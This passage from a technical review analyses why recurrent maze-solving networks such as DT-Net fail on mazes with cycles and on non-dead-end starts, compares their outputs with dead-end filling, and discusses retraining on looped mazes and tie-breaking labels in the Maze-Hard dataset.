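| 99×99 | 2,401 | 24 | almost none | 240 | almost none |

The same $p$ therefore produces more cycles in larger mazes. At $p = 0.01$, most 9×9 mazes have no cycles, while a typical 49×49 maze has five or six. If accuracy at a fixed $p$ falls as mazes grow, the cause could be the size, the number of cycles or both. Keeping the average at 1.6 cycles while going from 9×9 to 49×49 would require lowering $p$ from 0.1 to about 0.0028. That would separate the number of cycles from size, although the cycles would be much more thinly spread in the larger mazes.

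A higher $p$ gives a maze more alternative routes. At $p = 1$, opposite corners of a 9×9 maze have 70 shortest routes between them. This does not simply make the maze harder, because opening a wall can shorten the shortest route but never lengthen it. A procedure that spreads distances outward from the start therefore never needs more steps to reach the goal.

Percolation also removes dead ends, which complicates any test that combines cycles with dead-end starts. A dead end in the interior of the maze has three walls that could open, so it remains a dead end with probability $(1-p)^3$, or one in eight at $p = 0.5$. A dead end in a corner has only one such wall, so it remains one half the time at $p = 0.5$. As $p$ rises, more of the available start cells are therefore in corners and along the border. Ivanitskiy and colleagues warn that some mazes end up with no valid start or end point, and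 their software includes a formula for estimating how often this happens.

### Accuracy on mazes with cycles

DT-Net's accuracy drops rapidly as soon as $p$ rises above 0, and the results for PI-Net are nearly identical. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 30 iterations, as in training, and found that running it for longer did not change its outputs. More iterations let the network solve large acyclic mazes, but on mazes with cycles its output settles on a wrong answer, as the output of dead-end filling does.

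Accuracy at low $p$ can overstate a network's ability to handle cycles, because a network that failed on every maze with a cycle would still get credit for the acyclic ones. Only accuracy above the share of acyclic mazes shows that a network can handle any cycles. A fairer measure would exclude mazes where no wall opened.

Under the scoring rule, a network also fails if it marks the whole shortest route but leaves a stray loop in a far corner, just as it would if it had marked the wrong route. Low accuracy therefore shows that cycles disrupt the output, but finding out how requires examining the outputs.

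### Mazes from a different generator

Changing the maze generator does not always hurt performance. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) trained a cellular automaton on 1,000 mazes of size 30×30, with shortest routes as the targets. Each cell learns which positions to read from and can read beyond its immediate neighbours, so the design is not strictly local.

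They then ran the automaton, without further training, on 1,000 mazes of the same size from a generator based on Prim's algorithm, which grows a maze by repeatedly attaching a new cell to the part already built. These mazes differ from the training mazes in wall density and corridor shape. The automaton connected start and goal without crossing a wall in 100% of them, and its path was the shortest possible in 99.4%. On test mazes from the original generator, the figures were lower, at 98.6% and 94.2%.

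Better results on unfamiliar mazes suggest that the new mazes were easier, plausibly because they had fewer valid routes. Etcheverry and colleagues note that the 30×30 mazes in the original dataset often contain several valid routes, while the standard version of Prim's algorithm produces acyclic mazes, which have only one. If Spitznagel and Keuper used that version, their automaton trained on mazes that often had several routes and was tested on mazes with one. DT-Net faced the opposite change, from one route to several, so the two results are compatible. The success on Prim-style mazes shows that a recurrent solver can handle new corridor shapes, but it does not show how a solver that has never seen a cycle would cope with one.

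### Is it fair to test networks on mazes they never saw?

Knutson and colleagues concede that the failure on cycles is "perhaps unsurprising", since neither network saw a cycle in training. This is a strong objection to the cycle test, because training on acyclic mazes does not teach a network to pick the shortest route rather than keep every loop. A network that fails on cycles may also still have learned an algorithm, since dead-end filling is an algorithm and fails on the same mazes.

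The objection is weaker for tests that move the start cell, because the task stays the same. There is still one correct route, and both dead-end filling and a wavefront still find it.

If Knutson and colleagues are right about the dataset, a start with several neighbours is as new to the network as a cycle is. The green start square in every training image has exactly one opening beside it, so the filters were never trained on one with two or three. This helps to explain the pattern of results. In one iteration of DT-Net, each pixel depends only on the 11×11 pixels around it. A large acyclic maze consists of small patches that look much like those in a 9×9 maze, so little in it is new to the filters. A start with several neighbours adds one unfamiliar patch to a maze of any size, which fits a failure rate that stays level as mazes grow. A long cycle may contain no unfamiliar patch, because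 each part of it looks like ordinary corridor and the loop is visible only in the maze as a whole.

The start-cell failures are understandable, but they still count against the claim that DT-Net learned a correct procedure for acyclic mazes in general. It fails on more than a quarter of randomly started mazes of the same size it trained on. The claim is defensible if limited to acyclic mazes that start at a dead end, where DT-Net does very well up to 99×99. Knutson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled answer to what counts as learning an algorithm, or to which changes in the test mazes are reasonable. Even with the narrower claim, a user would have to know about the dead-end rule to judge when to trust the network, and the original description of the dataset does not mention it.

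## Comparing outputs and intermediate steps with dead-end filling

DT-Net's wrong answers on mazes with cycles look like those of dead-end filling, and Knutson and colleagues measured how closely, mainly by comparing final outputs. But two procedures can produce the same output and still work differently. For example, two sorting programs can return the same list even if one swaps neighbouring items and the other merges sorted halves. You can only tell them apart by looking at the list while they are sorting it.

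For a maze $d$, $F_r(d)$ is the set of cells still open after $r$ rounds of dead-end filling, and $F(d)$ is the set still open when filling stops. As before, $u_j$ is the hidden state after $j$ iterations and $P$ is the readout, whose image we can treat as a set of white cells.

- *Equal outputs* means that $P(u_K) = F(d)$ once the network has run for long enough.
- *Equal steps* means that a single rule $D$ for decoding the hidden state gives $D(u_j) = F_{r(j)}(d)$ at every iteration, where the round number $r(j)$ never goes down as $j$ goes up.

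The rule $D$ must be the same for all mazes, because one could find almost any algorithm in the hidden state if the rule could change from maze to maze. The round number $r(j)$ allows the network to work faster or slower than one round per iteration. Knutson and colleagues say that a network "emulates" an algorithm when their outputs agree, and they treat agreement between their intermediate steps as stronger evidence.

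### Agreement on 143,000 mazes

Knutson and colleagues wrote their own implementation of dead-end filling and ran it on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. DT-Net's output matched the algorithm's on 98.8% of the mazes and differed on about 1,700. The matches include any mazes on which both gave the same wrong answer.

Only mazes with cycles contribute to this evidence, because every correct solver agrees with dead-end filling on acyclic mazes and disagrees with it on the rest. A perfect shortest-path solver would reach 98.8% agreement only if 98.8% of the test mazes were acyclic. At $p = 0.1$, only 18.5% of 9×9 mazes are acyclic.

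The average could still flatter DT-Net if most of the test mazes were acyclic. Suppose that a share $a$ of them were, and that DT-Net agreed with filling on all of those. Its agreement on the mazes with cycles would then be

$$1 - \frac{0.012}{1 - a},$$

which is 97.6% if half the mazes are acyclic and 88% if nine in ten are. Knutson and colleagues also plot the agreement as a heatmap over size and percolation. They describe DT-Net's agreement there as near perfect and don't single out any part of the range as an exception. So the match appears to hold on mazes with cycles, where it counts.

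Among mazes with cycles, the comparison is most informative at intermediate values of the percolation parameter $p$, where a maze has both loops to keep and dead ends to close. As $p$ approaches 1, dead ends disappear, so dead-end filling closes almost nothing and outputs nearly the whole maze. A network that copied every open square would nearly match that output.

Hanging loops are another check, because dead-end filling keeps them and a procedure that collected possible routes would not. A large maze with a couple of dozen cycles usually has some, so near-perfect agreement with dead-end filling across maze sizes is also evidence against the route-collecting procedure. This agreement can't distinguish plain filling from the message-passing version, because both give the same result on every maze.

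PI-Net matches dead-end filling much less often. Its outputs usually look similar, but on mazes that are large or have many cycles, some stretches of white are missing. Knutson and colleagues take this to suggest that PI-Net has also learned to approximate dead-end filling, but less successfully. A low rate of exact matches can come from a small flaw in much the same procedure. If a network dropped each stretch of corridor with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, an output with 100 stretches would match only 37% of the time. The share of cells that agree would have been a more informative measure for PI-Net.

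Dead-end filling would not stop at a gap in the middle of a corridor, because the cells on either side of the gap have one open neighbour each, and it would close them too. PI-Net settles on an output that still has gaps, so either it doesn't use this rule, or its hidden state is correct and the readout is faulty. The gaps also don't seem to come from choosing one side of a loop. If they did, PI-Net would solve more mazes with cycles than DT-Net, but the two networks do about equally badly.

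### What the pictures in between show

In an acyclic maze, dead-end filling closes each off-route cell $v$ in round $h(v) + 1$, where $h(v)$ is the number of steps from $v$ to the farthest tip of the branch behind it. The tips of a branch therefore close first, and the cell next to the route closes last. With a wavefront of distances from the start, the cells near the start settle first. Anyone with the network could compute $h(v)$ and the distance from the start for every off-route cell, and check which better predicts the iteration at which the cell stops changing.

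The parity task in Schwarzschild's dissertation shows how the order in which a network fills in its output can help identify its algorithm. A recurrent network trained on 32-bit strings received a 40-bit string, and its output settled from the first bit to the last, much as a simple loop would compute it. Another standard method, which combines the bits in a tree, gives the same answer but fills it in differently, so only the intermediate outputs are evidence for the loop.

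For mazes, the most detailed reading of this kind comes from a researcher who, in early 2023, retrained the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9×9 mazes. The researcher ran it for 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze and plotted the output after each one, showing for every pixel the "on the route" score minus the "off the route" score. From the pictures, the researcher inferred roughly this procedure:

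1. Find the clear dead ends, meaning open squares with walls on three sides.
2. Paint the start and the goal positive and the dead ends negative.
3. At every iteration, spread both paints along the corridors.
4. At a junction, wait until paint has arrived through all but one of the arms. If all of it is negative, paint the junction negative and continue into the last arm. If any of it is positive, paint the junction positive and continue.

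The wait at a junction always ends because the maze has no loops. The researcher learned only afterwards that this process resembles a known method called dead-end filling, so expectation is less likely to have shaped the interpretation.

Negative paint that moves in from the tips is dead-end filling. The positive paint is an addition to that algorithm, and taken literally it would cause mistakes on ordinary acyclic mazes. Suppose the start and the goal are each one step from a junction whose third arm is a 20-cell dead-end corridor. Positive paint soon reaches the junction through two of its three arms, so the junction turns positive and sends positive paint down the corridor, where it meets the negative paint about halfway. Networks of this design solve nearly all acyclic mazes with a dead-end start, so they presumably handle such junctions differently.

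Message passing, which uses a separate message for each direction, is one way to implement dead-end filling. The plots contain a single number per pixel, so they can't show whether the hidden state stores separate messages. They are consistent with some version of dead-end filling but don't determine which one. They also come from one maze without cycles and from a new copy of the network, which may not have learned exactly what DT-Net learned.

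In *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies, Valentine and colleagues (2023) similarly write that a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images "seems to solve" acyclic mazes by discarding, at each iteration, every cell with one remaining neighbour except the start and the goal. This is one round per iteration, or $r(j) = j$ in the notation above, which is within DT-Net's speed limit of 1.25 cells per iteration. They describe this method only in passing, while proposing that transformers might discard dead ends too.

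Knutson and colleagues cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that DT-Net's intermediate steps match dead-end filling. They do not describe the evidence, and their reference list gives no venue for the work, so the citation adds little that a reader can check.

### Two other networks and an earlier reading

A differently built network seems to follow the same order. In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) trained a recurrent network that takes a maze as input and predicts only the next move towards the goal. For each iteration, they plotted how far the hidden state at each position was from its final value. This comes closer than a plot of outputs to testing whether the intermediate steps match, because it shows the hidden state directly.

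According to Esteves and colleagues, the network appears to have learned a parallel algorithm that starts with the dead ends. In a 35×35 example, only positions on the route between the start and the goal were still visibly changing at iteration 90. A single wave of distances from the start or the goal would not produce this order, since cells near its source would settle first and many dead ends would settle late. In a 61×61 example, the network predicted the right move once the hidden state around the start had settled, before the whole route had emerged.

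Esteves and colleagues also judged the order by eye. Their network has a different recurrent block and was trained without the progressive loss, so if it did learn a form of filling, the design of Bansal and colleagues isn't required for that. Filling may be an easy procedure to learn from mazes that give no reason to compare routes.

Different training can produce quite different intermediate pictures. In *MazeNet*, Díaz Ramos, Arikan and Baraniuk (2024) applied the architecture and progressive training of Bansal and colleagues to mazes with cycles, where the network had to connect two to four marked cells by the shortest set of passages. After removing the maze's open passages from the pictures, they saw exploratory paths grow out of the marked cells and become stable once the paths connected. When two routes were almost equally long, the output often alternated between them.

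Growth from the marked cells is not in itself a sign of search, since it can happen without any comparison of routes. The switching is more informative, because dead-end filling would leave both routes in place and never alternate between them. The same architecture can therefore produce steps that look nothing like filling. This makes the pictures from the retrained maze network, which show dead ends filled first, more meaningful, since networks of this kind don't always produce that pattern.

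The 2021 pictures from Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which one of two routes fades, are harder to compare with dead-end filling. The output stayed correct for two iterations, and then a few pixels flipped. Plain dead-end filling stops changing once it has finished, so this early network behaved differently at least at the end. It also lacked recall, which limits what we can infer about DT-Net from its pictures.

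### Whether filling makes the network an optimizer

The researcher who retrained the maze network was looking for mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves optimise for some objective, possibly not the one used in training. The researcher concluded that the network is technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points in a maze. But its range of goals is so narrow that it is not very useful for studying more capable optimizers.

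Calling dead-end filling "search" uses the term loosely. The painting procedure doesn't compare candidates, and the researcher points out that the task on these mazes is to find any route at all, since only one exists. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* uses "search" to mean explicitly considering possible future steps while deciding on the next one, and dead-end filling doesn't decide on a next step. The start and goal are coloured squares in the image, so to connect any two points the network only has to leave squares of those colours open.

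The same post warns that it may be hard to tell a sophisticated internal search from crude heuristics that are good enough for mazes. Mazes with cycles make the two easier to tell apart in DT-Net, because a working search would have to drop one side of a loop and DT-Net keeps both.

### Why the start-cell failures do not fit

Dead-end filling solves every acyclic maze from every start cell, so a network's rate of agreement with filling on these mazes equals its accuracy. For random starts on 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's rate is 72%, far below 98.8%. PI-Net matches filling less closely than DT-Net on mazes with cycles, but it agrees with filling on 94% of random-start mazes. Which network is closer to dead-end filling therefore depends on the mazes tested.

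Knutson and colleagues accordingly limit their claim, saying that DT-Net emulates dead-end filling at least when the start is a dead end, and that the failures at other starts reveal a mismatch. The abstract of Knutson's (2025) thesis on this work, *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, states the result without that limit.

DT-Net might run dead-end filling correctly everywhere except at the start. Filling needs a special rule there because it must never close the start, and the network had little opportunity to learn that rule in general. A start cell can have 15 arrangements of openings: four with one opening, six with two, four with three and one with all four. If every training maze had a dead-end start, training covered only the four arrangements with one opening.

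If the network fails to exempt the start from closing when the start has two or three openings, filling would erase the whole route. Filling first closes the side branches, which leaves the start with one open neighbour. The start then closes, the next cell on the route becomes a dead end and closes too, and so on to the goal. If the network instead also exempts the cells beside the start, the output gains a stray cell or two but is otherwise right.

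Some of DT-Net's failed outputs have only one or two wrong pixels, while others lack large parts of the route. Knutson and colleagues note that the mistakes in their printed examples are often in or right beside the start cell, but elsewhere they say the failures have no discernible pattern. Both descriptions can be true if the errors begin at the start cell and only sometimes spread.

The erasure explanation is easy to test. If it is right, the missing part of the route should begin at the maze's start and grow with further iterations until only the goal is left. A gap in the middle of the route, or one that stops growing early, would be evidence against it. It would also help to break down accuracy by the arrangement of openings, since grouping by the number of neighbours alone may hide a few arrangements that the network handles well.

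Alternatively, DT-Net may never have learned dead-end filling and may use another procedure that happens to give the same outputs when the start is a dead end. For example, the painting rule, read literally, sends positive paint out of the start at once, which is harmless when the only way out is the route. If the start had two more openings, positive paint would also run into two blind corridors. The same problem would arise at the goal, but goals in training probably often had several neighbours. If so, the network had to learn to hold the paint back at the goal but not at the start.

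This would explain why DT-Net has trouble only with the start, but it fits the sizes of the errors less well. Stray paint should run roughly halfway down a dead-end corridor before it meets the negative paint, so an error of only one or two pixels would require either a very short corridor or some later correction.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on cycles may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. They also ask whether these networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. The failures on cycles fit this well, because one simple rule predicts nearly all the wrong outputs. The start-cell failures look more like an ordinary breakdown. Failure is more likely when the start cell has more neighbours, but nobody has given a rule that predicts DT-Net's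 output.

Knutson and colleagues' phrase "approximately learns deadend-filling" could refer to the rate of agreement or to the range of mazes on which the network follows the algorithm exactly. The rate depends on which mazes are tested. DT-Net's would fall to about 85% on a test set made up in equal parts of mazes like the 143,000 and random-start acyclic 9×9 mazes. For exact agreement, the obvious candidates are acyclic mazes with dead-end starts, but any correct solver would agree with dead-end filling on those.

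The phrase could also mean that DT-Net's mechanism is dead-end filling with a faulty part. This would be the most useful thing to know, because we could then predict where the network will fail. But it has the least evidence, because it is a claim about intermediate steps, and the detailed pictures of those steps come from a different copy of the network on an acyclic maze. One could test it by plotting DT-Net's output at each iteration on mazes where the start has three open neighbours. If the mechanism is dead-end filling with a fault at the start, side branches far from the start should still close from their tips inward, and the first wrong pixels should appear at or right beside the start.

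## Training on mazes with cycles, where several routes may be correct

DT-Net keeps loops in its output because its training never penalised that. On an acyclic maze, several different rules produce the same picture. A rule could mark the shortest route, the longest route that repeats no cell, every cell on any route that repeats no cell, or every cell that dead-end filling leaves open. The table applies these rules to two mazes from earlier: the six-cell maze with cells s, a, b, t, c and d, and the maze with a loop at the end of a side corridor.

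| Rule | Six-cell maze, no loop | Six-cell maze, c and d connected | Maze with a hanging loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | s–a–b–t | s–a–b–t | Route only |
| Longest route | s–a–b–t | s–a–c–d–b–t | Route only |
| Every cell on some route | s–a–b–t | All six cells | Route only |
| Dead-end filling | s–a–b–t | All six cells | Route, corridor and loop |

Training makes the total error $\sum_d \ell(f(d), y(d))$ small, where $f(d)$ is the network's output for maze $d$, $y(d)$ is the stored solution and the sum runs over the training mazes. Two networks that agree on every acyclic maze have the same error on acyclic training mazes, even if they treat loops differently. Adding more or larger acyclic mazes would not distinguish them. A single maze with a loop between start and goal, one side longer than the other, distinguishes the shortest-route rule from the other three.

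### Is this goal misgeneralization?

Knutson and colleagues suggest the term "goal misgeneralization" for DT-Net's failures on mazes with cycles. The term comes from work on agents that learn by reward. For example, a game-playing agent might train on levels where a coin always lies at the right-hand end. It gets the coin every time, but it may have learned only to run to the right. If someone then moves the coin, the agent still plays skilfully but runs past it. The agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct throughout.

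DT-Net was meant to find the shortest route, and its labels were correct, but on mazes with cycles its outputs follow the dead-end filling algorithm instead.

One objection to calling this goal misgeneralization is that nobody has found a goal in DT-Net. The network takes no actions and, as far as anyone has shown, does not represent what a good route would be. It computes a function from pictures to pictures that matches the intended one on the training mazes and differs from it elsewhere. The same is true of any network that does well in training and badly on unfamiliar inputs. If all of these count as goal misgeneralization, the term adds nothing to saying that the training data did not determine the function.

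A defender of the term can reply that it describes a real difference in behaviour, regardless of how the network works internally. One can predict DT-Net's outputs on mazes with cycles by assuming a wrong target, but nobody has managed to predict its start-cell failures this way.

That defence seems fair, but it supports only the behavioural sense of "goal". A stronger sense would require evidence that the network reaches the same end by different means when its usual method is blocked. Recovery from a scrambled hidden state is not enough, because filling by messages also recovers and has no goal in any interesting sense. Knutson and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they claim. They write in their discussion that goal misgeneralization "may be the cause", but in their abstract that the results show logical extrapolation is not immune to it.

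Either description leads to the same remedy, which is to train on mazes where the candidate rules give different answers.

### Retraining with loops in the training mazes

Knutson and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on 9×9 mazes with percolation $p$ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. They used three designs:

- DT-Net, with the same size and progressive loss as the original.
- IT-Net, an equilibrium model that they built as a variant of DT-Net, with 1.37 million weights. It replaced PI-Net, whose published code they found hard to adapt for training.
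- FF-Net, a feed-forward network with a fixed 30 layers and 8.89 million weights.

According to Knutson and colleagues' appendix, each training run used 100,000 mazes, with a tenth held back for validation, and went through the data 100 times. The eighteen runs took about ten GPU hours each, and choosing the settings beforehand took hundreds more. The heatmaps show accuracy for each combination of test maze size and percolation, measured on 1,000 mazes per combination.

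Overall accuracy rises as the training mazes include more cycles, as expected, because most of the test mazes have cycles too. Knutson and colleagues were surprised that accuracy already jumps, especially for DT-Net, when the training percolation goes from 0 to only 0.01. They suggest that DT-Net may switch to a different class of algorithm that can handle cycles.

They also write that performance improves dramatically if even "a tiny fraction" of training mazes contain cycles. But 0.01 is the chance that each wall is removed, so about 15% of the 9×9 mazes contain a cycle, or over 13,000 in a training set of 90,000. At $p = 0.001$ the share is 1.6%, or about 1,400 mazes. Raising $p$ from 0 to just 0.01 therefore changes the training data substantially, so a jump in accuracy is weaker evidence for a sudden switch of algorithm than it first appears. Accuracy could also improve steadily with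 $p$ and look abrupt only because the tested settings are widely spaced.

At the other end of the scale, percolation produces the most loops but far less variety, so "diversifying" is the wrong word for it. At $p = 0.99$, all 16 walls are open in 85% of the mazes, which therefore share the same open 5×5 grid and differ only in where the start and the goal are. There are 600 ways to place a start and a goal on 25 cells, or 520 if they may not be neighbours. So roughly 77,000 of the 90,000 training mazes are drawn from at most 600 distinct images.

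### What the networks learned from the loops

The three designs learned different things from the same acyclic mazes. Among the networks trained at $p = 0$, IT-Net solves mazes with cycles best, although its training mazes had none. DT-Net trained at $p = 0$ solves larger mazes perfectly. The labels are equally compatible with keeping loops and with breaking them, so the difference must come from the design, the training method or chance. A single run per setting is not enough to tell which.

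Knutson and colleagues show two IT-Net outputs on mazes with cycles. In both, the network returns a single unbroken route rather than a ring. Dead-end filling cannot narrow a loop to one route. In one maze, the network found a shortest route different from the stored one. In the other, it found a valid route that was too long, 11 steps against 8 by their count. (Two routes between the same cells on a square grid always differ by an even number of steps, so one of those numbers must be wrong.) The second output shows that a network can choose one side of a loop without reliably choosing the shorter one.

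As training percolation rises, DT-Net and IT-Net improve in much the same way on average over all test mazes. Knutson and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends more on the variety of the training data than on the choice of network. That is reasonable for the average, but at $p = 0$ the two networks are good at different things, which the average doesn't show.

No known algorithm accounts for the outputs of the retrained networks. Knutson and colleagues again compared these outputs with those of dead-end filling, and describe the networks' predictions as less consistent in character than those of the original DT-Net. The only pattern they found was that accuracy falls as the test mazes become less like the training mazes, as one would expect of almost any neural network.

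This is partly due to the comparison method. Dead-end filling was easy to recognise because it makes distinctive errors. A wavefront of distances is never wrong, so the outputs of a network that ran one correctly would look exactly like those of any other correct solver. Identifying a better algorithm from outputs alone would require finding a characteristic mistake. Otherwise, one has to examine the intermediate steps.

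The accuracy figures combine two skills that would be useful to measure separately. One is removing a hanging loop, which takes no comparison of lengths. The other is picking the shorter side of a loop between the start and the goal. A network could gain a lot of accuracy just by removing hanging loops, but only picking the shorter side is a sign of search.

### Why larger mazes became harder

As training percolation rises, the networks get worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues call this paradoxical, since the same change in training raises overall accuracy.

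Part of the effect may have nothing to do with size, because larger mazes contain more loops at the same percolation. Suppose that a network is equally good at any size but mishandles each opened wall with a probability of 5%. At $p = 0.1$, each of the $(g-1)^2$ walls then spoils the answer with probability 0.005, and the network's accuracy is

$$(1 - 0.005)^{(g-1)^2}.$$

This gives 92% for 9×9 mazes and 37% for 29×29 mazes, without any weakness on large mazes as such.

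Acyclic test mazes avoid this confusion because their size changes while the number of loops stays at zero. Knutson and colleagues describe the decline across the heatmaps as a whole and give no separate figure for acyclic mazes, which would be the most informative comparison. If the retrained networks still solved large acyclic mazes, they would have kept something like filling and added an unreliable way to handle loops. If they failed, training on mazes with loops would have replaced a procedure that scales with one that does not.

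A rule for loops may also work poorly on larger mazes. To choose the shorter side of a loop, a network has to compare the lengths of the two sides, and larger mazes can have loops far longer than the 24 cells possible in a 9×9 maze.

The network might instead learn to recognise and repair small loops by their pattern, without comparing route lengths. This is possible because the smallest loop has four cells and covers 6×6 pixels of the image, well inside the 11×11 patch that affects a pixel in one iteration of DT-Net. This approach would work well on 9×9 mazes but fail on long loops. Sorting the errors by loop length would test this idea without training new networks.

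### When more than one route is correct

In a maze with cycles, several routes can tie for shortest, but the label marks only one of them as correct. A rule based on route length can't distinguish that route from the others.

Open mazes often have several equally short routes. In a fully open 5×5 grid, the shortest route is unique only if the start and goal share a row or column. If the start and goal are not allowed to be neighbours, 400 of the 520 possible placements have more than one shortest route.

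A network that predicts each pixel separately can respond to ties by producing something that is not a route at all. Take six cells with every passage open:

```
s — a — b
|   |   |
c — e — t
```

Suppose a maze has three shortest routes from s to t, each three steps long: s–a–b–t, s–a–e–t and s–c–e–t. If the labels use each route equally often, cells a and e are on the labelled route two thirds of the time, as are the passages from s to a and from e to t. Cells b and c and all the other passages, including the one between a and e, are on it one third of the time.

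The network colours a pixel white if it is more likely than not to be on the route. So it marks s, a, e and t but leaves the passage between a and e black, which creates a gap in the middle of the route. The network fails even though it has learned all it can about the labels, because the most likely values of the individual pixels do not together form the most likely route.

If the labels always break ties in the same way, each maze has a definite answer again, which makes the problem easier in one respect. But the network then has to learn the labeling program's tie-breaking rule as well as how to solve mazes.

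### Maze-Hard and its tie-breaking rule

Much recent work on recurrent solvers uses the Maze-Hard dataset, which has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30×30 grid. Every labelled route has at least 110 steps. Wang and colleagues released it in 2025 with their Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that updates two hidden states at different speeds. In Maze-Hard, each square of the picture is one position a route can occupy, so the sizes are not directly comparable with those of the 9×9 family.

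Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Reasoners* that most Maze-Hard mazes have more than one shortest route. Each independent choice between two equally short ways round an obstacle doubles the number of routes, so 13 such choices would give about 8,000 routes and 33 would give over eight billion. The label for each maze contains one route, found by A*, a search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which squares to explore first.

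Researchers usually score Maze-Hard by exact match, so an output counts only if it equals the stored route. A solver that always found a shortest route but broke ties differently from the labelling program could score close to zero. If a maze has 10,000 shortest routes and the solver picks one at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the label. A high exact-match score therefore shows that a network has learned both to find a route and to break ties as the labelling program does.

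A mistake in training the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) shows why tied routes matter. Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced TRM in 2025 as a simplified successor to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Its code can enlarge the training set by rotating and reflecting each maze together with its labelled route. This is harmless when a maze has only one solution, but it produces contradictory labels when several routes tie.

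Suppose the start is at the top left of an open four-cell square, the goal is at the bottom right, and the labelling program goes right before going down. The label then runs along the top. Reflecting the picture across the diagonal from start to goal leaves the maze unchanged but moves the label to the left side, so the training set contains the same picture with two different answers.

In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found that adding rotations and reflections reduced the share of test mazes on which TRM matched the label from 84.6% to 11.7%. When they recomputed the route for every transformed maze with the original tie-breaking rule, the share rose to 94.5%.

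The fair comparison is between 11.7% and 94.5%, since both networks trained on the same transformed mazes and only the labels differed. The gain from 84.6% to 94.5% reflects the larger training set. The 94.5% is also somewhat inflated, because Glass and colleagues averaged the best checkpoints of two training runs, chosen by test score. At the end of training, one run still scored 93.8%, but the other had dropped to 72.1%.

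Some of the outputs for the other 88.3% of mazes may have been correct shortest routes that differed from the label in one tie, and others may have had gaps like the one in the six-cell example. Exact match counts both as wrong, so the network may have found a route in more than 11.7% of the mazes.

One remedy is to stop treating a single route as the target. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, train a recurrent network whose iterations lower a learned score, which they call an energy. For problems with several valid solutions, they compare the prediction with each available solution and train it towards the closest one. In symbols, they replace $\ell(f(d), y(d))$ by

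$$\min_{y \in Y(d)} \ell(f(d), y),$$

where $Y(d)$ is a set of correct answers.

Such a loss can be used for mazes without listing every tied route. Because the error is a sum over pixels, finding the tied route closest to the current prediction is a small route-finding problem. One can compute every cell's distance from the start, keep only the steps that lie on shortest routes to the goal, and find the route through them with the lowest total error.

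### What changes with the scoring rule

Etcheverry and colleagues also trained a neural cellular automaton on Maze-Hard, and they distinguish three standards for its output. An output is valid if it is a single unbroken route from start to goal that doesn't branch or cross a wall. It is optimal if it is also as short as possible, and exact if it equals the label. Their automaton, which has about 41,000 weights, scored 86.6% by exact match when trained on the A* labels and 94.7% when trained on labels from breadth-first search. Running the automaton 128 times in parallel on each maze and using its own confidence to select one run raised the scores to 89.2% and 96.2%.

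More than 98% of the model's predictions were valid routes with either set of labels. So with the A* labels, roughly one output in ten correctly connected the start to the goal but still counted as a failure. Some of these routes may have been longer than necessary.

The gap between 86.6% with A* labels and 94.7% with breadth-first search labels could come entirely from extra training mazes, so it doesn't show that A* labels are harder for a local network to imitate. Etcheverry and colleagues trained with rotations and reflections only for breadth-first search, where they recomputed the labels each time. TRM gained about ten percentage points from correctly labelled rotations and reflections without any change of search algorithm. A* labels might still be harder to imitate, because no cell has access to the estimate of remaining distance that guides A*. Etcheverry and colleagues chose these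 labels partly to see whether a local network could reproduce them anyway.

The scoring rule also affects what can be concluded about extra iterations. On Maze-Hard, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly when networks ran for longer. They attribute this to the labels, because training rewards only one of many correct routes and penalises the rest. That is plausible, and they report that training stayed unstable even after extensive tuning. But exact-match accuracy would also stay flat if the extra iterations turned broken routes into valid ones that differed from the stored route. Scoring the same outputs for validity and length would distinguish between the two explanations.

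The scoring rule does not affect the main results for the 9×9 family. The size tests use acyclic mazes, which have only one correct route. In their retraining experiment, Knutson and colleagues accept any shortest route, so the way they score ties explains neither the jump at $p = 0.01$ nor the weaker extrapolation.

### Signs that a local network compares routes

Maze-Hard's loops let us see a network replace one complete route with a better one, which acyclic mazes can't show. In an example from Etcheverry and colleagues, the automaton quickly settles the stretches where there is no choice. It then connects start and goal by a valid route that is too long, changes to a shorter one, and finally stays with a route of minimal length. Dead-end filling could not produce this sequence, because it never removes either side of a loop.

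The automaton's timing suggests how it solves the mazes. Etcheverry and colleagues recorded how many updates its output took to reach the labelled route and stop changing. On the 679 mazes that both the automaton and TRM solved, the average was 42 updates, with a standard deviation of 21. Each cell reads only its eight neighbours, so a wave of distances that follows the open squares can advance at most two steps of the route per update, and only when it cuts a corner. The routes are at least 110 steps long, so such a wave needs at least 55 updates to get from the start to the goal. Two waves that meet in the middle and trace their way back need about as many.

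On a typical maze, the output was final before a full wavefront procedure could have finished. The automaton probably works out most of the route from nearby structure, in many places at once, much as filling does. Where two ways round an obstacle differ in length, signals need to travel only round that obstacle, not across the whole maze. This would be a modest form of search that makes many small comparisons instead of comparing complete routes. However, the printed example is a single maze, and nobody has tested whether lengthening one side of a loop makes the automaton switch to the other.

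TRM, in which every square can use information from every other square at each step, needed about three updates of its answer on the same mazes. Its intermediate pictures go almost directly to the solution, so they show much less about how the network found it.

### Maze-Unique, a dataset with a single route

To remove the ambiguity, Huang and colleagues built Maze-Unique, which also has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30×30 grid. They generated acyclic mazes, drew start and goal positions at random, and kept pairs whose route length fell within a target range. The average route has about 120 steps, slightly more than the 114 in Maze-Hard. On these mazes, networks did improve when they ran longer.

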